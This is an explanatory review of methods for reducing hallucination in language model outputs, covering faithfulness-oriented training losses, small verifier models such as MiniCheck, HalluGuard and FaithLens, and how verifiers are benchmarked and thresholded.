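# Reducing hallucination with faithfulness training losses and small verifiers

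## Unsupported content and where it can be reduced

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The result reads fluently whether or not it has any basis, and researchers call the unsupported parts hallucinations. A summary of a meeting may name a person who never spoke, or an answer drawn from a company's files may include a price that no file contains. One way to reduce hallucinations is to train the model further (fine-tuning) with an objective that penalises unsupported statements. Another is to have the unchanged model write several versions of the same text and use a second, usually much smaller model, called a verifier, to pick the version with the best support.

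### Faithfulness and factuality

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed, from output unrelated to the original sentence in machine translation, through its use in summarisation, to its present loose use for anything fluent and wrong. To show the problem this causes, they describe a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct.

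A text's *source* is the document, dialogue, record or set of retrieved passages it is supposed to be based on. *Faithfulness* is agreement with that source, and *factuality* is agreement with the world, whatever the source contains. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines hallucination in terms of faithfulness, as a span of words in the summary that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and sound inferences do not count. Unsupported content can be intrinsic or extrinsic. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material in the source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that puts the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and a summary that puts it in a mountain range. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something the source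 does not contain.

A summary can be faithful to its source without being factual, or the reverse. If an article falsely claims that a large study has shown a common vitamin to cure influenza, a summary that reports the claim as written is faithful but not factual, while one that silently reverses it is factual but unfaithful and misinforms readers about the article. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of documents, identical except that one made a claim in line with what models have learned and the other made the opposing claim. Every model they tested was less faithful to the opposing version, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points under a plain prompt, even though a faithful summary with a separate, open disclaimer still counted as faithful. Some of the summaries reversed the claim without indicating that they had done so.

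Maynez and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, a true statement that the source does not support. A BBC article describes how Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly gives it as 2016.

When a summary's job is to report its source, it is safer to count all additions as unsupported, even true ones, because neither a reader who has only the summary nor a verifier that checks it only against the source can tell the true additions from the false. Maynez and colleagues put the share of extrinsic hallucinations that were erroneous at over 90%. The summary with the correct year, for example, also named a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. They would still accept true additions that lead to better summaries, and *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality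 of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much of the hallucinated content it examined agreed with world knowledge and could supply useful background.

### How a model picks its words

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results over all tokens. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this step with a model that is given a passage about Paris 2024 but still favours "Tokyo" because of its training. If those were the only two tokens, with a logit of 3 for Tokyo and 2 for Paris, the probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27.

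The program next samples a token, which means drawing one at random in those proportions, then appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, Tokyo's share rises to 0.88, and close to zero the program nearly always picks the top token. At a temperature of 1, about one run in four of this toy model produces the right city. The same model can therefore write both a faithful text and an unfaithful one from the same source by chance, and any method that chooses among several outputs depends on that variation.

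### Why the standard loss breeds invention

Fine-tuning starts from pairs, each made up of a source and a reference text that somebody considers a good output for it. The standard loss, the number that training makes as small as possible, is the negative log-likelihood of the reference, also called log loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | D, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here D is the source, xₜ is the token at position t of the reference, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the source and the earlier tokens. With natural logarithms, a reference token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The sum weights every token equally, whether or not the source supports it.

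This can do harm because references often contain information that their sources do not. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) gives an example from Gigaword, a collection of news articles and headlines. The text reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system after five years. The headline says the upgrade will reach businesses on Thursday, but the text doesn't mention a day of the week.

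If the model initially gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is 4.61. The model can't work out the day, but it can learn that headlines of this sort tend to end with one. Giving the seven days equal probability lowers the loss to 1.95. This reduction of 2.66 is larger than any still possible on a supported word like "Microsoft" that already has a probability of 0.5, where even certainty would lower the loss by only 0.69. The model therefore reduces its loss most by learning to end headlines with a day. When it later writes a headline of its own, it picks a day, and if all seven are equally common, it is wrong about six times in seven.

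Log loss also forces the model to give bad references some probability, because the loss has no upper limit and is infinite for a reference with probability zero. Kang and Hashimoto show the effect by fitting a single bell curve to data with a valid cluster and some invalid points off to one side. The fitted curve spans both groups and peaks between them, where there is hardly any data.

Reference summaries often contain facts that the source text does not support. Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% needed facts absent from the text. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in 76.9% of the references in XSum, a collection of BBC articles that uses each article's opening sentence as its summary. The journalists who wrote those sentences were drawing on knowledge that the rest of the article did not contain.

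Doctors also include unsupported statements in the summaries they write for patients. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested whether such statements in the references cause models to hallucinate. They had two medical students mark every statement in 100 doctor-written summaries that the hospital notes did not support, then removed or replaced those statements. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary after fine-tuning on the original texts and still produced 1.55 after fine-tuning on the cleaned ones. The number of missing key facts hardly changed (3.77 against 3.73), so the drop did not come from leaving out more key facts. The test covered only 20 patients and the counts varied a great deal between them, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

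A similar problem arises when a model answers from memory, with no source, but the mismatch is then between the reference and what the model already knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on versions of the same data that differed in the share of claims the model could already recall, then asked it for biographies of 500 people. When the training texts kept only known claims, evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in its answers. The figure was 39.5% with half the claims unknown and 39.1% with all of them unknown, so making only half the claims known brought almost no benefit. However, the model trained only on known claims also refused 214 of the 500 requests, compared with 13 and 4 in the other two conditions.

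Rewarding models for guessing may not fully explain hallucinations in answers from memory. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, identify interference between new and stored facts as a main cause. After learning that an invented city, "Bergadena", is in Greece, a model began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. Replacing the city-like name with a meaningless code prevented this effect.

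A dependable check for unsupported content in references has to compare the text with its source, because a high training loss does not always identify such content. A word that the source does not support should be hard to predict, and Kang and Hashimoto found a higher average loss for headlines with new facts (34.3 against 20.5). They proposed dropping the examples with the highest loss from training. However, *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports only a marginal difference in loss between clean and noisy examples, and many remaining hallucinations after such training.

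### Pam, Robert and the balloons

A short chat from SAMSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, shows why such a check is difficult. The example appears in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Pam reminds Robert that he offered to help with Tom's birthday. She has to shop, cook and clean, and has no time to collect the balloons. Robert asks where they are, and Pam mentions a shop in the city centre. He says that's no problem and asks her to text him the address. She thanks him, and the chat ends.

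Four models, each the product of a different kind of fine-tuning, summarised it.

| Candidate | Fine-tuning | Content of the summary | Support in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Baseline, faithful examples only | Pam is busy and cannot fetch the balloons; Robert agrees to help by providing the shop's address | The address is the wrong way round |
| B | Gradient ascent | Pam wants help with the birthday, including the balloons; Robert agrees and asks for the address | Full |
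| C | Unlikelihood training | As B, with the balloons as Pam's specific request | Full |
| D | Task vector negation | Pam wants help with shopping, cooking and cleaning; Robert agrees, and Pam provides the address | The chores are Pam's own, and she never gives an address |

The error in A is only a few words long, and everything in it (Robert, the shop, the address) also occurs in the chat. A check for names or objects missing from the source would therefore miss the error, and a verifier has to determine who asked whom for what to catch it. One chat is not enough to rank the training methods, and the method behind D raised average faithfulness scores in most of the tests.

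### Precision, recall and F1

Summary A is mostly right, and a measure should reflect that. One way is to split the summary into claims, the smallest statements that a person could check separately. Summary A makes six: Pam asked for help with the birthday; she has to shop, cook and clean; she has no time to fetch the balloons; the shop is in the city centre; Robert agreed to help; Robert provides the address. The chat supports five of them. The *precision* of an output is the share of its claims that the source supports, here 5/6 or 0.83. A finer or coarser split would give a different number. Precision doesn't measure omissions, so it should be used with *coverage*, the share of the important facts that the output includes.

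For a verifier the same words apply to its warnings. Say that 20 of 100 summaries contain unsupported content, and that the verifier flags 25 summaries, 15 of them rightly. Its precision is the share of its flags that are right, 15/25 or 0.60. Its *recall* is the share of the bad summaries that it caught, 15/20 or 0.75. *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

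The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. For example, a verifier that flagged all 100 summaries would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. Their ordinary average is 0.60, but F1 is 0.33.

The same measures apply to any yes-or-no decision. Becker and colleagues use them to assess refusals on a test that mixes answerable questions with questions about concepts that do not exist. After ordinary fine-tuning, 79.0% of the model's refusals were justified (precision), but it refused only 43.9% of the unanswerable questions (recall), for an F1 of 56.4%. Training on claims that the model could recall lowered precision to 71.4% but raised recall to 66.3% and F1 to 68.8%. Which model is better depends on whether unjustified refusals or answers to unanswerable questions do more harm.

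### Two places to act

The first place to act is the generator, the model that writes the output. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of each token, and a different loss can push the probability of unsupported ones down. The work happens once, and afterwards the model writes at its usual speed. The second place is after generation. Here the weights stay as they are, and a verifier scores several candidates and keeps the best. Given the four summaries of Pam's chat, it would need to prefer B or C. The method also works on a generator whose weights are out of reach, but it costs extra computation for every output, and it cannot help when all the candidates are bad. (Prompts and direct changes to the token scores during writing are further options, which Zhang and colleagues review.)

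The same verifier can be used to select a model's outputs and to train the model. Maynez and colleagues used an entailment classifier, which predicts whether one text follows from another, to choose among summaries from four systems. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%. Cao and colleagues used their hallucination detector as a reward during training, and the summaries became more factual.

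When the verifier is also used in training, its flaws affect training as well as selection. Maynez and colleagues mention the simplest flaw, which is that a summariser that only copied the first sentence of each document would get a perfect score, because that sentence follows from the document.

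## Building a small verifier

A large general model can serve as a verifier from a prompt alone, but re-scoring needs a verdict on every candidate, and using the verdicts to train a generator takes many thousands more. Most work on verifiers therefore tries to get the accuracy of a large model out of one with a few billion parameters or fewer. (The number of parameters, another word for weights, is the usual measure of a model's size.)

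### How much text to judge at once

The verifier that needs the least compute gives one verdict on the whole output, but it can easily miss a single wrong claim among many correct ones. Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, found that hallucinations were harder to detect when a smaller share of an output's words was unsupported, and that outputs with a small share were more common. A single verdict also doesn't show whether a summary has one bad claim in six, like summary A of Pam's chat, or is wrong throughout.

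Judging each claim separately avoids both problems but takes many more calls to the verifier. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of FActScore, which splits biographies into claims. A biography of 110 to 150 words yields 26 to 41 claims, and checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls. MiniCheck judges whole sentences instead, and reached high accuracy without splitting them into claims. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a later verifier, whose average score rose only from 86.4 to 86.6 when GPT-4.1 split the text into claims first.

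Some verifiers label every token of the output as supported or unsupported. One pass over the text then shows which words are unsupported, and the whole output fails if any token is labeled unsupported. The training labels are expensive because people have to mark the exact words that the source does not support.

A sentence can contain several claims, and it passes only if the source supports all of them. For example, Summary A says that Robert agrees to help by providing the shop's address. The chat supports the claim that he agrees to help, because he says it's no problem after Pam mentions the shop. But he never provides the address. The only line that mentions one is his own request that Pam text it to him, so the sentence fails.

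A supported claim can depend on more than one line. Pam mentions a shop in the city centre, and we know the balloons are there only because Robert has just asked where they are. A verifier that compares a claim with one line at a time would reject this claim.

### From entailment to reasoning

The oldest small verifiers are entailment classifiers. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2020), Kryściński and colleagues trained one called FactCC on errors they generated by rule, such as swapping a name or a number in a source sentence or adding a "not". Entailment models had mostly learned from pairs of single sentences, so SummaC (Laban and colleagues, 2022) compares each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the source and keeps the best match.

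AlignScore (2023) used broader training data. According to Si and colleagues, it has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples of seven tasks. In their tests, its accuracy still ranged from 45.7 on one set of news summaries to 92.2 on a set of answers to search queries.

A token classifier also reads the source and the output together, but it returns the probability that each token is unsupported. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) builds one on ModernBERT, an encoder, meaning a model that reads text in both directions and doesn't generate any. The input is the source, the question and the answer in one sequence. Only the answer tokens count towards the training loss, so the model doesn't use capacity to label the source. After training, neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 form an unsupported span.

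The larger version has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU. Kovács and Recski tested it on RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people marked the unsupported spans. Its F1 for whole outputs was 79.22%, compared with 63.4% for prompted GPT-4 Turbo and 78.7% for a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

The newest verifiers are small generative models that write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter verifier with and without this reasoning, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims the verifier passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. The verifier scored 75.7% with reasoning and 67.6% without it, where random guessing gives 50%. However, the reasoning takes time to generate and can itself be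 wrong. *RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues) found that the errors of such verifiers are strongly associated with reasoning that does not refer explicitly to evidence in the source.

### How MiniCheck makes its training data

Errors made by rules, like FactCC's, are easy to produce, but they don't require a model to combine information from different sentences or check several facts in one claim. Collections of real errors with human labels are mostly too small for training, and researchers need them for testing. Tang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to write documents and controlled exactly which facts had support.

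Take the claim that Pam has no time to fetch the balloons, which are in the city centre. Their method would turn it into training data as follows (the shop's name is made up for this example):

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts. Here there are two: Pam has no time to fetch the balloons, and the balloons are in the city centre.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the location, they could be "The balloons are at Hartley's" and "Hartley's is in the city centre".
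3. GPT-4 writes a document that mentions all four sentences in its own words and doesn't state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out, for example the one that places Hartley's in the city centre. The balloons and the shop are still there, but the location no longer has support. GPT-4 then checks that the missing fact doesn't follow from the other half of its pair and the remaining facts. If it does, the document is thrown away.
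5. The program forms every smaller claim that the facts allow and pairs it with each document. The shortened document still supports the claim that Pam has no time, but no claim that includes the location.

The last step produces nearly identical documents, one that supports a claim and one that doesn't. A model can't get both right from the claim's wording alone, or by counting the words the claim and document share.

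Documents written in this way may not resemble real ones, so a second method starts from documents that people wrote. It splits each document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The method then deletes the sentences of a part one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The method also compares each summary with the other two parts, which may support some of the same facts in different words.

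The two methods together produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an entailment dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong. Their best verifier, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost, by their 2024 estimate. It also beat earlier specialised verifiers by 4 to 10 percentage points with less fine-tuning data. One of them, AlignScore, had used more than a hundred times as much, which suggests that the difficulty of the examples matters more than their number.

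### Sources too long to read at once

MiniCheck's synthetic documents average fewer than 200 words. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by contracts of 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and regulatory filings of more than 100,000, but most small verifiers in use can read only about 8,000.

One solution is to cut the source into chunks, score the claim against each chunk and keep the highest score:

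s(c) = maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, c)

Here c is the claim, Dⱼ is chunk number j, and M is the verifier's score. Tang and colleagues use the same rule when a claim comes with several documents, assuming that one document is enough to support it. The rule fails when the evidence is split between chunks. If a cut falls between Robert's question and Pam's answer, neither chunk supports the claim that the balloons are in the city centre, and the verifier wrongly flags the claim as unsupported.

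Taking the maximum also makes an unsupported claim more likely to pass when the source is longer. If the verifier wrongly accepts such a claim on 2% of chunks and its errors are independent, the false acceptance rate rises from 2% with one chunk to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, with 20 chunks. Overlapping chunks split fewer facts but add more chances for a false acceptance.

The alternative is an encoder that can read the whole source. Liu and colleagues extended ModernBERT to 32,000 tokens. They found that simply training it on longer texts made it worse at using distant evidence, because the model can usually predict a hidden word from its neighbours. They therefore chose words that occurred in both halves of a text and hid them in the second half, so that the model had to use the first half to recover them.

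They tested the result on 337 examples averaging about 17,500 tokens, half of which contained errors inserted by a language model. The long-context verifier found 55% of the unsupported content. A verifier limited to 8,000 tokens, which had to cut off the source in 95% of the examples, found 6%. This comparison shows that cutting off the source hurts detection, but it doesn't test chunking, because the 8,000-token verifier never received the rest of the document.

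In a separate test, the extended encoder reliably used evidence up to about 2,000 tokens away but struggled beyond 4,000. On the short texts of RAGTruth, it did slightly worse than LettuceDetect at judging whole outputs (an F1 of 77.0% against 79.2%) and clearly worse at labelling tokens (0.53 against 0.62). It is fast, though, taking 63 milliseconds for a source of 24,000 tokens.

### Cross-entropy and its alternatives

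The standard loss for a verifier is cross-entropy, which is log loss applied to a yes-or-no verdict:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the verifier's probability that the text is unsupported, and y is 1 if it really is and 0 if not.

Unsupported content made up only 5.9% of the characters in the parts of RAGTruth that Yamada and Arase (2026) used for training in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*. A verifier that never flagged anything would therefore label about 94% of the characters correctly. One response is to multiply the first term of the loss by a number w above 1, called the negative weight, so that the loss penalizes a missed unsupported token more than a false alarm.

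The trouble is that this changes what the probabilities mean. Take a group of tokens that look alike to the verifier, of which a share q is unsupported. Plain cross-entropy is lowest when p = q. The weighted loss is lowest at

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If one token in ten in a group is unsupported and w is 10, the best value of p is 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier flags the whole group, even though nine in ten of its tokens are supported.

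Liu and colleagues found that heavily weighted cross-entropy raised recall but sharply lowered precision, as did focal loss, which reduces the contribution of examples that the model already gets right. Plain cross-entropy gave the best F1. Training data in which 89 to 100% of the answers contained hallucinations, compared with 43% in RAGTruth, caused a similar problem by making the verifier flag too readily. Someone who wants higher recall can train with plain cross-entropy and lower the threshold afterwards, which has much the same effect as weighting the loss and is easier to undo.

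A triplet loss adds information that cross-entropy doesn't use, namely that one output for a source is better than another. Yamada and Arase trained their 2025 verifier on triplets of a source, a faithful output and an unfaithful one. The model turns each text into a vector, and the loss is

max(0, α + d(source, faithful) − d(source, unfaithful))

where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and α is a margin, set here to 1. If the faithful output is at distance 0.2 from the source and the unfaithful one at 0.3, the loss is 0.9. It reaches zero only when the unfaithful output is at least 1 further away. They added this loss to cross-entropy rather than replacing it.

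With RoBERTa, an encoder of 125 million parameters, F1 rose from 66.8% to 69.5%. Recall rose from 58.2% to 83.1%, but precision fell from 78.3% to 59.8%, so whether this is an improvement depends on which kind of error is worse. A larger generative model gained almost nothing (68.5% to 68.6%). On summaries, the RoBERTa verifier reached only 41.4%, compared with 63.6% for GPT-4o. The method also needs at least one good and one bad output for every source, so Yamada and Arase had to leave out sources whose outputs were all good or all bad.

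A 2026 paper builds a verifier on a different idea, that a model should be able to predict a supported word from the source. The verifier hides each word of the output and looks for the source token that best matches the gap. The training loss strengthens the match for supported spans and weakens it for unsupported ones. The verifier has the advantage of also showing which part of the source it matched.

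This approach works better for additions than for contradictions. In a manual check, the verifier misjudged 12 of 71 words that had no basis in the source, but 32 of 41 that contradicted it. The error in summary A is a contradiction, so this verifier might well miss it.

### Rewarding a verifier for finding the right words

Reinforcement learning trains a verifier on its own attempts. The verifier generates several answers to the same question, and training scores each one with a reward and makes the better ones more likely. Most work on reasoning verifiers uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

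*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su et al., 2026) found that models that reason before answering can produce a correct answer when given several attempts, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reinforce. The paper's verifier, RL4HS, is trained with span-F1 as the reward, which is the F1 score between the characters the verifier marks as hallucinated and those that people marked.

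This reward encourages marking too little, because a verifier can earn the full reward on a clean output by marking nothing, but on an output with hallucinations it has to find the exact words. RL4HS therefore includes a correction that treats the two kinds of output differently.

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds HA-GRM, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to supply the reward for training a generator. During its own training, HA-GRM receives a reward of 0 if its output has the wrong format, 1 if only the format is right, and 1 + span-F1 (at most 2) if the verdict is also right.

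Suppose people marked the 31-character span "by providing the shop's address" in summary A. Span-F1 is twice the number of characters that both the people and the verifier marked, divided by the sum of the lengths of the two marked spans.

| Verifier's answer | Span-F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | not used | 0 |
| Supported | not used | 1 |
| Unsupported, marks "cannot fetch the balloons" | 0 | 1 |
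| Unsupported, marks "the shop's address" (18 characters) | 36/49 = 0.73 | 1.73 |
| Unsupported, marks everything from "Robert" onwards (53 characters) | 62/84 = 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Unsupported, marks exactly the right words | 1 | 2 |

A correct verdict for the wrong reason gets no more reward than a wrong verdict. If a group of four answers had rewards of 1, 1, 1.73 and 1.74, the average would be 1.37, and training would make the last two more likely and the first two less likely.

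When an output has no unsupported spans and the verifier marks none, span-F1 is zero divided by zero. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 1 in this case. HA-GRM's reward only makes sense with the same convention, because otherwise a correct "supported" verdict would receive no more reward than a false alarm.

On RAGTruth, HA-GRM reached an F1 of 78.08% for whole outputs. The same model scored 74.58% without this training and 66.37% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead. GPT-4o scored 69.64%.

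That last figure makes fine-tuning look worse than it was. Yu and colleagues trained on summaries and question answering, but not on RAGTruth's third task, writing descriptions of businesses from structured data. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the untrained one on summaries (66.10% against 65.76%) and much better on question answering (70.48% against 54.67%). On the third task, it missed almost half of the bad outputs and its F1 was 65.09%, compared with 85.41% for the untrained model and 83.94% for HA-GRM. Reinforcement learning thus gave similar gains on the familiar tasks and did far less harm on the unfamiliar one.

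Fine-tuning does very well when it covers all three types. Dong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write several answers with reasoning for each of about 5,000 examples, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the answers with the highest span-F1. They then trained the model further with different kinds of reinforcement learning.

| Verifier | Parameters | Task types in training | F1, whole outputs | Span-F1 |
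|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large | 396 million | 3 | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| HA-GRM, SFT only | 4 billion | 2 | 66.4 | 44.6 |
| HA-GRM | 4 billion | 2 | 78.1 | 50.4 |
| Dong and colleagues, SFT only | 4 billion | 3 | 84.7 | 58.7 |
| Dong and colleagues, SFT then GRPO | 4 billion | 3 | 84.0 | 60.2 |
| SOPO | 4 billion | 3 | 84.8 | 63.3 |

Reinforcement learning made almost no difference to the verdicts here, but it improved the marking of spans. For re-scoring, which uses only the verdict, careful fine-tuning on the right kinds of text may be enough. Size also matters less than one might expect. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter version of RL4HS has a span-F1 of 58.3, slightly below that of LettuceDetect, a much smaller model trained with plain cross-entropy.

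SOPO's extra gain comes from hints. If every answer in a group gets a reward of zero, all the advantages are zero, and the verifier learns nothing from the hardest examples. In SOPO, when an attempt scores below 0.6, a larger model may provide comments on the faulty steps and a guiding question, without giving away the answer. The verifier then tries again. Each extra turn lowers the reward, so that the verifier doesn't depend on the hints. On four other benchmarks, SOPO had a higher average than GRPO, but it was not clearly better than a version with RL4HS's correction.

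Span rewards require labelled spans, which are not always available. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a verifier that learns from errors written by a small generator. Because such a generator can't mark its own errors reliably, the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right. HA-GRM's results suggest that leaving out the span reward makes verdicts only slightly worse. Without the span term, its F1 for whole outputs fell from 78.08% to 77.40%, though span-F1 fell from 50.38% to 44.43%.

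### Filtering the data and explaining the verdict

HalluGuard and FaithLens both learn from examples written by larger models, and both give a reason for each verdict. They differ in how they select the examples and what they reward.

To train HalluGuard, Bergeron and colleagues started with about 86,000 web documents. They used Llama 3.3 to rewrite the documents in 18 styles and then add a supported or unsupported claim to each. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion then classified every claim and generated a justification. In each pair of answers, the larger model's was the preferred one and the smaller model's the rejected one. The researchers dropped pairs where the larger model's verdict didn't match the intended label, and then pairs where two other large models didn't both pick its answer, which left 75,360. They trained HalluGuard on these pairs with ORPO, a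 loss that combines ordinary fine-tuning with a term that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 75.7% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools eleven human-labelled datasets. GPT-4o averaged 75.9%, and a later 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck averaged 77.4%. But the 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% before this training, and most of the improvement came from two of the datasets. On the RAGTruth part, its accuracy rose only from 83.7% to 84.0%.

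Replacing ORPO with ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average to 48.1%, which is worse than guessing. Bergeron and colleagues count any answer in the wrong format as an error, so some of this drop may come from formatting errors rather than wrong judgements.

HalluGuard's results on RAGTruth show that a verifier can have good balanced accuracy and still raise many false alarms. It caught 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims (78%) and passed 91% of the supported ones. But there were over 15,000 supported claims, so it wrongly flagged 1,396 of them, and only 41% of its warnings were correct.

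Si and colleagues filtered more strictly, which cut their training data as a whole from 52,000 examples to 28,000. For the fine-tuning stage, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for existing examples, and kept only those that passed three tests:

- The verdict had to match the known label.
- The explanation had to make the correct label more probable for the model that they were about to train.
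- The example had to be useful for different kinds of text. They grouped the data into clusters and took the central example of each. A new example passed if showing it to the model made the correct label more probable for at least half of these central examples.

The fine-tuned model then went through GRPO with rewards for the correct verdict, the correct format and the explanation. The explanation's score depended on whether an untrained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached the correct verdict when given that explanation. An explanation that points out that Robert asks for the address, and doesn't provide it, should pass this test. An explanation that merely states the verdict might also pass, which is a weakness of the method.

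FaithLens, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 86.4 over twelve datasets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 56.3 for the untrained model. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. FaithLens scored 81.2 without the filters and 82.6 without reinforcement learning. For HalluGuard, removing the filter that relied on two other models lowered the score by only 0.4 points. That filter had less effect because it had removed just 9% of the data.

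The reward for explanations improved the verdicts slightly (they scored 85.7 without it) and the explanations more. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations at 90.4 on average, against 84.7 without the reward. People who compared 120 of them with GPT-4o's explanations more often preferred FaithLens for helpfulness and informativeness, but GPT-4o for readability.

The scores of HalluGuard and FaithLens are not directly comparable. Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, because earlier work had found 9.1% of the examples in the original benchmarks ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. They also reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, instead of balanced accuracy. But both comparisons include the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. HalluGuard scored 1.7 points below it and FaithLens 5.7 points above, which favours FaithLens, although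 FaithLens is twice the size of HalluGuard.

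## Testing a verifier and setting its threshold

Anyone relying on a verifier needs to know how often it is wrong on text like their own, and whether it tends to miss errors or raise false alarms. Public benchmarks give a rough answer, though their scores depend heavily on how people labelled the examples and which measure they use.

### What the benchmarks contain

Each example in LLM-AggreFact is labelled for whether a source supports a claim. The first version, in *MiniCheck*, combined ten datasets, including summaries of news and dialogue, answers to search queries, and Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite. People labelled every claim. Models wrote all the claims except the Wikipedia sentences, and nobody deliberately added errors. The maintainers later added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset, and their page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, describes the annotators as experts.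 Most claims are single sentences, but in the part made from CNN articles, each label covers a whole summary of about three sentences.

The test split has 29,320 claims, of which 16,371 come from RAGTruth and 358 from the Wikipedia dataset. The leaderboard scores each dataset separately and takes the unweighted average of the scores, so one Wikipedia claim counts on average about 46 times as much as one RAGTruth claim.

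The original RAGTruth has finer labels, which mark the unsupported words in answers, summaries and descriptions of businesses. It has nearly 18,000 outputs, 2,700 for testing and the rest for training, so many developers train and test their verifiers on the same kind of output.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, October 2026) converts six datasets with human-marked spans to one format, giving 6,461 test examples. Besides RAGTruth's three tasks, the datasets cover translation, biographies and questions answered without a supplied source. RAGTruth accounts for 41% of the examples, and another 31% are summaries by models that predate today's language models. Huang and Lane did not check the quality of the original labels.

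### Why plain accuracy misleads

The CNN part of LLM-AggreFact has 501 supported summaries and 57 unsupported ones. A verifier that passed everything would be right 89.8% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, because it would pass all of the supported summaries and catch none of the unsupported ones.

Two real systems show the same problem. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a system their company sells, which combines the answers of three models, and also tested one of those models, Reader A, by itself. The combined system passed 476 of the supported CNN summaries and caught 33 of the unsupported ones, while Reader A passed 488 and caught 21. Each was right 509 times, a plain accuracy of 91.2%, but balanced accuracy was 76.5% for the combined system and 67.1% for Reader A.

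Verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can still make very different errors. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on ExpertQA, another part of LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck did nearly the reverse, with the same balanced accuracy. The study also found that on 5 of its 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either verifier were flagged by both.

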